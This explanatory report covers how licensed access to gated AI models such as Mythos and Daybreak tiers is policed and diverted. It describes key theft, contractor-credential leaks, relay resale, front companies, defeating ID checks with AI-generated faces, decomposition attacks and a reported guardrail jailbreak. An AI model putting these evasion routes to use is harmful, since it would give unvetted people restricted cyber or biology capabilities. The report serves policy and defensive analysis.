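# Diversion of Licensed AI Model Access and How Licensees Police It

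## What is licensed access to an AI model, and what counts as diversion?

The most capable AI models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run in data centres, and customers use them over the internet without holding a copy. Most of these models are open to anyone with an account and a means of paying, but in 2026 both companies limited certain models, or certain abilities of models, to users they had vetted. They did this mainly because those models are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic also refuses to serve customers in some countries, including China. For two and a half weeks in June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to hold a licence before letting any foreigner use its two strongest models.

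Access to an AI model is licensed when a provider (the company that runs the model and grants access to it) or a government allows a named party, the licensee, to use the model on stated conditions. Diversion occurs when that access passes to someone without permission, whether or not the licensee intends it. The term comes from the control of physical goods such as medicines and arms, and much of the difficulty with AI models arises because access to a service does not behave like a physical good.

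### How customers reach a remote model

An ordinary user opens an account and types into a web page or an app. A business more often connects its own software through an application programming interface (API). Its program sends a request with the model's name and the input text, and the provider's server returns the output. Each request includes a key, a long string of characters that identifies the account to check and bill. The server doesn't check who is using the key, so anyone with a shared or stolen key can use the account. Customers can also buy access to the same models through a cloud platform. OpenAI, for example, offers restricted cybersecurity models through Amazon's Bedrock service, under a separate version of its contract.

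Special permission attaches to the same accounts and keys. OpenAI's contract terms for vetted security users define "Approved Access Credentials" as the organisation's ID, API keys and individual user IDs that OpenAI has approved. A gated model, meaning one that the provider releases only to vetted users, can be a separate model with its own name or a public model that refuses less. In the second case, the licensee receives no separate model, only permission to use the public one with looser safeguards. OpenAI's overview of the programme describes a field in the API request that users can set to request looser safeguards, which takes effect only when the request comes from an approved project.

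The provider can see a good deal about the accounts that use its model. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company used IP addresses, request metadata and signs such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing to tie thousands of accounts to three Chinese AI laboratories. In one case, Anthropic says, the metadata led to individual researchers. The provider can also read prompts and answers for as long as its contract with the customer lets it keep them. Anthropic made 30 days' retention a condition of using its model Fable 5 so that it could study attacks on the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

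None of this shows who is using the model, or why. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system, and any purpose they state could be false. This explains the interest in know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. But Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that checks on those who rent computers to train models apply to large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas requests to a finished model are small, very numerous and often written by other programs.

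### Permission by contract and permission by the state

Most licensed access rests on a contract. The provider writes the terms and can change them when it likes, which can change who counts as an authorised user. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) describes one such change. Anthropic's regional restrictions already barred use in certain countries, but companies from those countries kept buying access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the bar to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is controlled by a company from an unsupported region. This includes any organisation that such companies own by more than 50%, directly or indirectly.

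Government permission is newer and has a weaker legal basis. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter. Fable is a version of Mythos, the gated model, with extra guardrails for public use. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos, and on 30 June he withdrew it for both models. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

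Lawyers doubted that the department had the power. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, noted that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. LawAI's survey of existing US government powers, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, had concluded that a full licensing regime for AI would almost certainly need new legislation. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The June order is a precedent, but no court has confirmed it.

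A government request can also restrict access, which falls somewhere between a contract and a licence. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement as a long-term default. Users outside that group lacked permission in practice, although no law barred their access.

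A later US rule concerns rented chips, though it is easy to confuse with the licensing of model access. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences when data centres abroad give companies from China and certain other countries remote use of large amounts of advanced computing power. The rule comes close to model access in only one respect. In *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), Jones Day interprets it as also requiring a licence when someone uses the rented power to train or supply models for entities in those countries.

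Licensees come in three kinds. An end user, such as a bank's security team, may use the model for its own work. A distributor, such as a cloud platform, may resell access, and it often knows the final customer better than the provider does. A provider becomes a licensee when a government licenses it, and it can then divert access too. Anthropic would have breached the June order if it had let a foreign engineer on its staff keep using Mythos without a licence.

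### The forms of diversion

Resale is the clearest form of diversion. Chinese relay services pool accounts and forward their customers' requests so that the provider does not see who is making them. These services have sold access to Anthropic's Claude models for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. They keep prices down partly by using stolen credentials, which is also a form of diversion. The licensee whose key was stolen gains nothing, may not know about the theft, and contributed to it only by being careless with the key.

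Sharing access informally can be diversion even when no money changes hands. Suppose a penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their own systems) has approval for one of OpenAI's cyber tiers and sends the access key to a friend at another firm. OpenAI's terms allow access only for the customer's own personnel unless OpenAI consents in writing, which would make the sharing lawful distribution. Without that consent, sharing the key is diversion, even if the friend is perfectly respectable.

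With a front company, the deception comes before the licence rather than after it. In the milder version, which Anthropic complained of, a firm in a barred country sets up a subsidiary abroad, the subsidiary signs the contract, and the parent uses the model. Some of these subsidiaries were real businesses and could argue, until Anthropic changed its terms, that they broke no rule. A shell company that exists only to pass an identity check cannot make that argument.

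Contractors are a weak point because they need access to do their work. In April 2026, members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview, an early version of the gated model, on the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes this to the credentials of one member who worked for a firm that evaluates models for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's location from previously leaked information about Anthropic's habits. Anthropic said it had no sign that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems. The press accounts all rely on Bloomberg's report, which drew on documents, screenshots, a live demonstration and one person familiar with the matter. It therefore seems well established that the group had access, but the details are less certain.

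The last form of diversion can look like ordinary business. A security company with approved access might build a website scanner that forwards any visitor's questions to the restricted model. Thousands of products use ordinary models this way, but doing it with a gated model gives the restricted ability to people nobody has vetted. OpenAI therefore prohibits resale, proxying, embedding and customer-facing use for its vetted tiers. An engineer can also divert access by accident, by connecting the wrong key to a product.

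### Three neighbouring problems

Misuse by the licensee is different from diversion. If the approved penetration tester attacks a hospital that never agreed to a test, the access is still with the customer the provider approved, but the vetting has failed. Some of the same rules cover both problems, and a single OpenAI clause requires customers to report both unauthorised access and use for unapproved purposes. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can involve either problem. A laboratory that does it through its own valid account, against the terms, is misusing its licence, and one that does it through a relay service is also buying diverted access.

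Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is worse for the provider than any diversion. A thief with the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the provider can't see requests or cut off access.

Jailbreaking means using prompts to get past a model's safeguards. A reported jailbreak set off the June 2026 order. A company, Amazon according to Gold, had told the government about a way around Fable's guardrails that was said to give Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that other public models could find the same flaws. No access changed hands, since anyone with an ordinary account could have tried the technique. Wybitul calls resistance to jailbreaks "orthogonal" to the question of who is asking, and the remedies do differ, since jailbreaking calls for better safeguards and diversion calls for better custody of access.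 But diverted access to a gated model is worth less to a buyer who can get the same abilities by jailbreaking the public one.

### Access compared with a physical good

| | Physical controlled good | Remote access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Taking it back | Someone has to find it and seize it | The provider closes the account or switches off the model |
| Watching its use | Hard after delivery | Requests pass through servers that the provider or its cloud partner runs |
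| Giving it away | The licensee has less left | The licensee and many others can use it at once |
| Noticing a loss | A stock count shows a gap | There is no gap, at most a larger bill |
| After the licence ends | Remaining stock is still out there | Access stops, but users keep every output |

The first two rows favour the provider, as the June order shows. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 in the afternoon and shut off both models the same day. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). No drug or rifle maker could recall its product that fast. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic shut out everybody because it had no technical way to block only foreigners at such short notice. A provider can cut off a particular group only if it can identify the group's members. It knows their accounts, keys and addresses, but to act on nationality or employer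 it must have collected that information beforehand.

Observation has a similar limit. Anthropic says it caught one laboratory, MiniMax, mid-campaign, before it released the model it was training. It also says that a single relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. Over the three campaigns, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. That average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account would hardly make any one account stand out, so the pattern was visible only across accounts.

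Because a model can serve many people at once, licensees also have less reason to guard their access. A pharmacist who illegally sells pills has to explain the missing stock, but someone who lends out a key still has the key, and how much others can use it depends on usage limits and who pays the bill. Closing an account doesn't recover the answers already obtained through it, so an attack program the model wrote will still work, and a rival model trained on 16 million exchanges will keep the abilities it gained.

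### Why a gated leak and a regional evasion carry different risks

A provider restricts access to a model because of what it could do for anyone with bad intentions. Gold cites experts who believe Mythos can exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace, and a vetted user of such a model gets help that the public version would refuse. One unlicensed user may be able to cause serious harm in a single session. The forum members who gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, but that was luck rather than a result of Anthropic's controls.

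Someone who evades a regional restriction usually gets the same product that the provider sells openly elsewhere, with its refusals in place. A student in Shanghai who uses Claude to debug homework adds almost no risk. Anthropic's stated reasons for the restriction concern organisations: companies that a government can compel to share data or help its intelligence services, applications that end up serving an adversary's military, and distillation by competitors. These harms grow with volume and build up over months. Distillation could eventually bring them closer to the gated case because, as Anthropic argues, a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That argument is plausible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing rivals from copying its models.

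This difference affects how to judge a control. One that cut unlicensed use by 90% would achieve most of the purpose of a regional restriction, because it would make large-scale extraction slow and expensive. With a gated model, the remaining 10% could still include the one user the gate was meant to stop. The categories can overlap. For example, a relay service might obtain access to a gated model and sell it in a barred country. The June order also applied a nationality test to a model that Anthropic had gated because of its abilities.

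## How are current access regimes designed to prevent diversion?

Companies that restrict access to AI models take most of their precautions before a customer sends its first request. They check who the applicant is, require a promise not to pass the access on, and tie the permission to particular accounts or keys. The strictness of the checks varies widely. OpenAI requires a government ID and, from individuals, a physical security key before it loosens its models' cyber safeguards. A new customer for Anthropic's ordinary models on Amazon's cloud gets access as soon as it submits a short form.

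### Daybreak, from application to suspension

OpenAI's programme for vetted security users, Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), is the easiest regime to follow from start to finish because OpenAI publishes both contract terms and set-up instructions.

An organisation applies by filling in a form about itself, its main contact, its existing relationship with OpenAI and the security work it plans to do. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the contact and carries out a "Know Your Business" check, after which OpenAI reviews whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. The person applying must show a government ID. OpenAI lists some of the factors it considers, including the intended use and how far the applicant could help cybersecurity more widely, but it gives no threshold for approval. Signing a large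 contract does not guarantee approval.

These checks establish that a company exists and that a real person applied on its behalf. They reveal less about the work, which the applicant describes in its own words. OpenAI says in its current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect the measures to prevent all misuse and that it also relies on its other safeguards.

Successful applicants get one of two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes several of OpenAI's general models refuse less often, so that a security team can analyse malware or check which software flaws matter most. Daybreak Red adds models specialised for security work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, and covers more aggressive tasks, such as writing a working exploit for an authorised test. Red users need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, another of the specialised models. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

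OpenAI relies heavily on physical security keys to control individual access. Individual users need a paid plan and at least one key, and OpenAI turns off password sign-in and login codes sent by email or text message. It gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. Unlike a password, a key must be physically present at sign-in, which makes casual sharing awkward and defeats most phishing. Someone who has already signed in can still run a friend's requests.

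Organisations with Red must enforce single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's own system. By default, API access to GPT-6 Cyber also works only from approved internet addresses. A thief who copies a key therefore can't simply use it from home, though an employee could still relay outsiders' requests from inside the company network.

The looser safeguards are off by default, even after approval. An owner of the customer's API organisation has to enable them for a particular project, and the project's owner can't do it alone. For staff who use ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, a workspace owner assigns the permission to chosen roles. Codex users then have to turn on a setting themselves. These steps mainly protect against accidental diversion.

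OpenAI has relaxed this separation somewhat. In June 2026 it told customers to reserve an entire organisation or workspace for internal security work, with no customer-facing traffic. By November customers could keep an internal-only project in an organisation that also served the public. This is more convenient for a software company with one large OpenAI account, but the boundary between restricted and ordinary use now depends more on how the customer configures its projects.

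### What a Daybreak customer promises

OpenAI's application form also contains the contract. The Lithuanian edition, *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, includes the legal terms in English, as they stood in August 2026. The terms ban customers from sharing or selling access to outsiders without OpenAI's written consent, and limit access within the customer's company to personnel with "a valid need". The customer must tell OpenAI if anything on the application form changes, and failing to do so is a material breach.

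The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials. If it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has used them without authority, it must notify OpenAI immediately. OpenAI can respond however it thinks necessary, including by asking for more documents, adding conditions, suing, or suspending or ending the access without a refund.

The customer's financial exposure is unusually wide. The customer must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over credential use that violated the terms, and the liability limits in OpenAI's standard agreement don't apply. If a thief used a bank's stolen key to hack a hospital and the hospital sued OpenAI, the bank could, on a plain reading, have to pay. This gives customers a strong reason to protect their keys, but it may also make them wary of reporting a leak, since the terms offer no leniency for self-reporting.

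The terms say much less about the customer's internal controls. They don't require the customer to log which employee used the model for what, to review its list of users at set intervals, or to accept inspections. OpenAI can demand further assurances at any time, but the terms set no schedule for rechecking a customer. A security firm could pass the check in June, lose half its staff by December and still hold the same approval, as long as its answers on the form were still correct.

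Under extra terms for government work, contractors and security vendors may use the government version only to support the approved government task, not for their own general security or products. The ordinary programme prohibits companies from building Daybreak into a service for outside customers. OpenAI refers companies that want to do this to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. These partners would be distributors, so it is important to know who would vet their customers, but OpenAI's overview of Daybreak does not explain this.

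### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

Anthropic's equivalent began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the group had a few dozen members, including large technology companies and the US government. On 9 June Anthropic offered the same users an upgrade to Mythos 5.

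Anthropic adds partners periodically, in consultation with the US government. It has said it wants a broader programme to which security organisations can apply "in a more systematic manner", but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that there was no clear timeline. A provider that chooses partners by hand can know a few dozen organisations far better than it could know thousands of applicants. But Anthropic doesn't choose its partners' staff or suppliers, and the outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April reportedly did so through a contractor's credentials.

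Anthropic compensates partly by keeping records. Its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 also covers Mythos 5, including traffic that arrives through other companies' clouds. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers separately request zero data retention, but then generally requires an arrangement called Private Safety Processing for their Red API projects. Anthropic's rule is simpler and probably better for investigating a leak, though a company with confidential code may dislike it.

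The launch post for Mythos 5 gives no selection criteria, no requirements for how partners must guard their access, and no route of appeal for organisations that Anthropic turns down. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, criticises AI companies more generally. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access but objects that each company sets its own, without shared standards or clear recourse for those it leaves out. Publishing selection criteria could help a front company tailor its application to them, but publishing an appeals process would probably be less useful to an attacker.

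### Tying risky answers to verified users

Access restrictions can also apply to one subject at a time. Anthropic planned a biology programme that would give selected researchers a version of Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. When other users ask Fable about a sensitive biological topic, a weaker model answers. Anthropic later narrowed these restrictions but kept them for virology, toxicology and molecular design. It said that trusted access should eventually give professionals the capabilities these restrictions withhold.

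Wybitul had proposed a general version of this in 2025. With help from experts, the provider sorts sensitive knowledge into categories and decides what proof a user needs for each. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. While the model writes an answer, the system classifies it and checks whether the user has the required proof. If not, the system can refuse and explain how to get verified, or let a borderline answer through and record it for review.

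The main target is the decomposition attack, in which someone splits a question the model would refuse, such as how to modify a virus to escape the immune system, into a dozen innocent-looking questions that it may answer. Under Wybitul's scheme, the model refuses borderline questions by default, so the attacker needs a credential to get them answered.

The burden on ordinary users looks small. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Identity services cost less than $2 per user. He acknowledges that the scheme would link people's names to their questions and could disadvantage researchers in countries without suitable certificates. Nobody has tested whether a system can reliably sort answers into such categories, and some dangerous knowledge may be inseparable from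 what legitimate users need.

If attackers need a credential instead of a clever prompt, credentials become worth buying or stealing. The proposal covers how users qualify for answers, but has little on how the provider would know, six months later, whether a certified virologist is still the person using the account. It would also need something like Daybreak's hardware keys, although those verify only who signed in.

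### The rule on ownership

Since September 2025, Anthropic's regional restriction has depended on a customer's ownership as well as its location. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the change as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China in this way. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

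A subsidiary of one of those companies is an easy case, but chains of ownership and minority stakes are harder. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the Dublin firm, which is below the 50% threshold. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so the firm could also count as majority-owned. Anthropic wrote that the bar covers majority ownership, "directly or indirectly", without explaining how to calculate it. It also wrote that the bar covers ownership structures that put an organisation under such control, which would probably catch the Dublin firm either way, though the announcement doesn't define control.

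The ownership rule also doesn't specify who checks. Company registers don't always show the real owners, and an applicant that wants to hide its parent is unlikely to disclose it. Anthropic's standard terms help a little once it becomes suspicious, because they require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. The rule is probably most effective against large, law-abiding companies whose lawyers read the terms, and least effective against a firm set up to evade it.

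### What cloud platforms have to do

Many businesses don't get Claude directly from Anthropic but use it through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), or through Google's or Microsoft's cloud. In October 2025 AWS made access to Bedrock's models automatic, as it announced in *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). First-time customers still had to submit a form to use Anthropic's models.

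The form for requesting model access on AWS Bedrock is a weak barrier to diversion. AWS's technical guide, *Request access to models*, lists the fields: company name, website, industry, whether the users are inside or outside the company, and a description of the use. A student can give a GitHub profile instead of a company website. AWS grants access immediately after submission, so no one reviews the answers first, and the submission also covers other accounts in the same organisation. One Bedrock endpoint, bedrock-mantle, doesn't require the form. False answers may still help an investigator later as evidence of intent.

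The customer signs in to AWS and pays through it, but Anthropic is legally the seller. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's terms, in which the customer accepts the list of supported regions, takes responsibility for all activity under its account and promises to report a compromised account promptly. The customer may build Claude into products for its own customers but may not resell the service without Anthropic's approval. The clause doesn't define reselling. It clearly allows an app that summarises contracts and bars an unapproved relay that forwards anything its customers type, but a general chat app with its own logo could count as either a product or resale.

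These terms bind the customer and Anthropic. They don't set out what AWS owes Anthropic if it signs up a barred company. Under an archived copy of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers agree that Anthropic is not responsible for the cloud platforms. The companies may well have settled this in private contracts, but the public can't tell whether a distributor loses anything when it fails to notice a front company.

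Anthropic seems to be getting more information from cloud platforms. Under an older version of Anthropic's Bedrock terms, AWS gave it figures on a customer's volume of use and notices of harmful content, but not the content itself. In June 2026 AWS changed its terms so that it could share metadata from requests to Anthropic's models with Anthropic, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such changes. For gated models, the model provider also still decides who gets access, so a customer who wants Daybreak through Bedrock needs OpenAI's approval.

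| Regime | Who checks the customer | Who is answerable | What the public terms leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak | Persona and OpenAI | The customer, without the usual limits on liability | How often OpenAI checks again, and how customers should supervise staff |
| Glasswing | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | Not stated publicly | Selection criteria, partners' duties and appeals |
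| Ownership rule | Anthropic, if it asks | The customer | What counts as control and how to trace owners |
| Ordinary Claude models on Bedrock | Mostly the customer, by describing itself | The customer, to Anthropic | What AWS must check, and what it loses by failing to |

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US government made access depend on users' nationality, which none of Anthropic's checks could reliably establish. The government had begun with a much milder policy, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified testing process. Developers of those models could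 then offer the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

The order also said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Citing a source familiar with the discussions, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) attributes this language to Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, and credits David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, with keeping the framework voluntary and the window short.

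A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back. On 12 June, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department issued its directive and access was shut down for all customers. Fortune (2026) noted that the directive applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad.

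Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The data a provider ordinarily holds are poor substitutes. An IP address indicates roughly where a request came from, so filtering by it would have let through an Indian engineer in California and blocked an American on holiday in Paris. A payment card shows only where the issuing bank is. Users behind business accounts are harder still to check, because one API key can serve a whole company, or a product with a million users who have no direct contact with Anthropic.

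To comply without a general shutdown, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from each user and a way of linking every request to the person who made it. Its business customers would have needed the same for their staff and users. Even Daybreak's entry check doesn't go that far for organisations, since it identifies the person who applies but not the other employees who later use the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data.

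The partial exemption of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, but not yet to Fable, which has more safeguards. Mythos presumably came back first because it had a short list of identifiable customers whom officials could approve. Anthropic's international Glasswing partners had to wait while the company negotiated.

Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the 30 June letter that ended the licence requirement for exports, transfers within a country and "deemed" exports (releases to foreigners already in the United States). Fable returned on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and later on cloud platforms.

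By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also says that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. If so, the directive did little to deny foreign users that particular ability. None of the commitments Anthropic announced when the episode ended concerned checking who its users are.

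### Licensing in practice, if not in name

Critics argued that the government had in effect introduced licensing. Shortly after the shutdown, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that developers now needed permission to release a leading model, and that this was the worst kind of licensing because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold. In August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, set out a fuller version of the argument.

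That argument depends on a sequence of events more than on any one of them. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 the limited launch that the White House had requested and told the government who its chosen partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. In early August officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress concludes that a company that has watched Anthropic lose two models in an evening can't treat a request as optional. HSF Kramer similarly warns its business clients that staying out of the framework carries a significant risk.

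The think tank calls the directive a "stark contradiction" of the executive order's disclaimer. The directive did contradict it as policy, but legally the disclaimer only prevents officials from citing that section of the order as their authority. The Commerce Department relied on its export-control powers instead, and whether those powers cover remote use of a model is a separate dispute. According to HSF Kramer, the department increasingly uses "is informed" letters, each of which imposes a licence requirement on one named company for particular products. It has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia. These letters need no general licensing system, which may be why the disclaimer didn't block the directive.

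"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the framework in June and July 2026, because OpenAI changed a launch it had already planned, complained about it, and waited for approval before going further. The word "licensing" is still open to question. The formal requirement applied to one company and lasted 18 days. Licensing systems normally have an application process, published conditions and a way to challenge a refusal, and the framework has no public version of any of these. Companies may also have their own reasons to cooperate. RUSI points out that early government access can help a company win contracts and keep out competitors.

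The executive order does little about diversion. It requires protections against leaks and insiders when the government receives early access to a model. It sets no comparable conditions for the trusted partners that officials help choose, and it doesn't specify who is responsible if one of them passes the access on. The unpublished framework may deal with this. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, a public law that at least sets out the regulator's powers to request information and evaluate models.

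## How does access reach unlicensed users, and on what scale?

Only one leak of a gated model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, has been described publicly in any detail. There is much more evidence of ordinary models reaching people in countries where the provider refuses to sell them. Most of those people are in China, where relay services advertise openly and several research groups have tried to measure the trade.

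### The leak of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations. Unauthorised users got in the same day. They shared a private channel on the chat service Discord, which The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes as a place for gathering intelligence on unreleased AI models.

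The group had one member's contractor credentials but also needed the model's web address, which it guessed from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier addresses. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group learned that pattern from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

The group had used the model regularly for about two weeks when Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, and Bloomberg reported that they still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access". This wording suggests that the company learned of the leak from the press, although it may have known more than it said. If it did learn that way, nobody had spotted the outsiders among the contractor's traffic for two weeks. Such outsiders are hard to spot because requests made with a contractor's credentials look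 like the contractor's work.

Anthropic confirmed little beyond the investigation, so the group's size, its methods, the contractor's role and the continuing use come from Bloomberg's reporting. The claim that the members were merely curious and attacked nobody also comes from that reporting, and the members had an obvious reason to make it.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". His number is a reasonable guess, since 50 organisations with 40 users each would make 2,000. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. But the group got in through one member's job, so its success isn't evidence that anyone else got in, though a foreign intelligence service may well have tried.

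### Suppliers, relays, sellers and buyers

Diverted access to ordinary models usually passes through several small businesses that need not know one another. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gives the fullest account of how they fit together in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), drawing on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations. Much of her evidence is circumstantial, as *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions, but technical studies have since supported parts of it.

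The chain starts with account suppliers. Some register accounts in bulk or buy them from their owners, and others sell the foreign phone numbers and payment cards that a new account needs. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian describes two ways around this check: AI-generated documents and faces, and agents who recruit real people in poorer countries to pass it. Her evidence for the recruitment is thin, consisting of conversations, desk research and a precedent from Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their irises, where middlemen sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30.

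Other suppliers steal access. In August 2026 Okta, a company that sells login software, examined a file of stolen data that had appeared on the messaging service Telegram. Kirk (2026) reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that the data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included dozens of valid API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one can skip the password.

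That find shows that stolen access is plentiful, but not that relays use it. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, provides better evidence that they do. In cases it handled, thieves connected stolen credentials to a relay within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before the victim stopped them. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* lists three recent thefts, which cost the victims nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000. The largest may also be among Unit 42's cases.

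Some supply may come from the providers' own distributors. An AI practitioner told Tech Planet, a Chinese technology outlet, that authorised local resellers buy access wholesale from companies such as Google and OpenAI, and that ordinary aggregators connect through them at less than the retail price. This is one person's account, and not every aggregator breaks the rules. If the account is right, some diversion starts with a licensee the provider chose, and checks on new accounts would miss it.

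The relay operator issues its customers its own keys, which work only on the relay's server. Day to day, the operator mostly replaces banned accounts, spreads the load over the rest and collects payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

Running a relay takes little capital or skill, because the main software packages are free and open source. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 relays whose addresses appeared in the code of academic papers. Eleven of them ran on one family of open-source software. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and only one relay had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the paper appeared.

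Advertising by these businesses also supports Qian's picture of specialised roles. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the public page of one widely used relay package lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sell model access through relays, seven sell residential proxies (connections that make traffic appear to come from someone's home) and two sell AI accounts. This division of labour makes the trade hard to shut down, because a provider that bans a relay's accounts does not remove the suppliers or the customers. Qian expects a replacement within hours.

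Some relays sell directly to users, and others sell wholesale to shops on Taobao, China's largest e-commerce site. Qian surveyed these shops in 2025 (*How to Use Banned US Models in China*). The most popular Claude seller had more than 50,000 transactions, and another seller listed Claude under "rings" and "necklaces". Many sellers had made a living topping up game accounts or getting round regional prices before they added AI models.

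China's government seems to largely tolerate the resale of access. It has explicitly banned ChatGPT, so sellers disguised ChatGPT subscriptions as books until censors noticed, but in 2025 a buyer could find Claude and Gemini by searching for their names. Relays that haven't registered with the authorities are illegal, though Qian finds that small ones usually escape punishment. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude.

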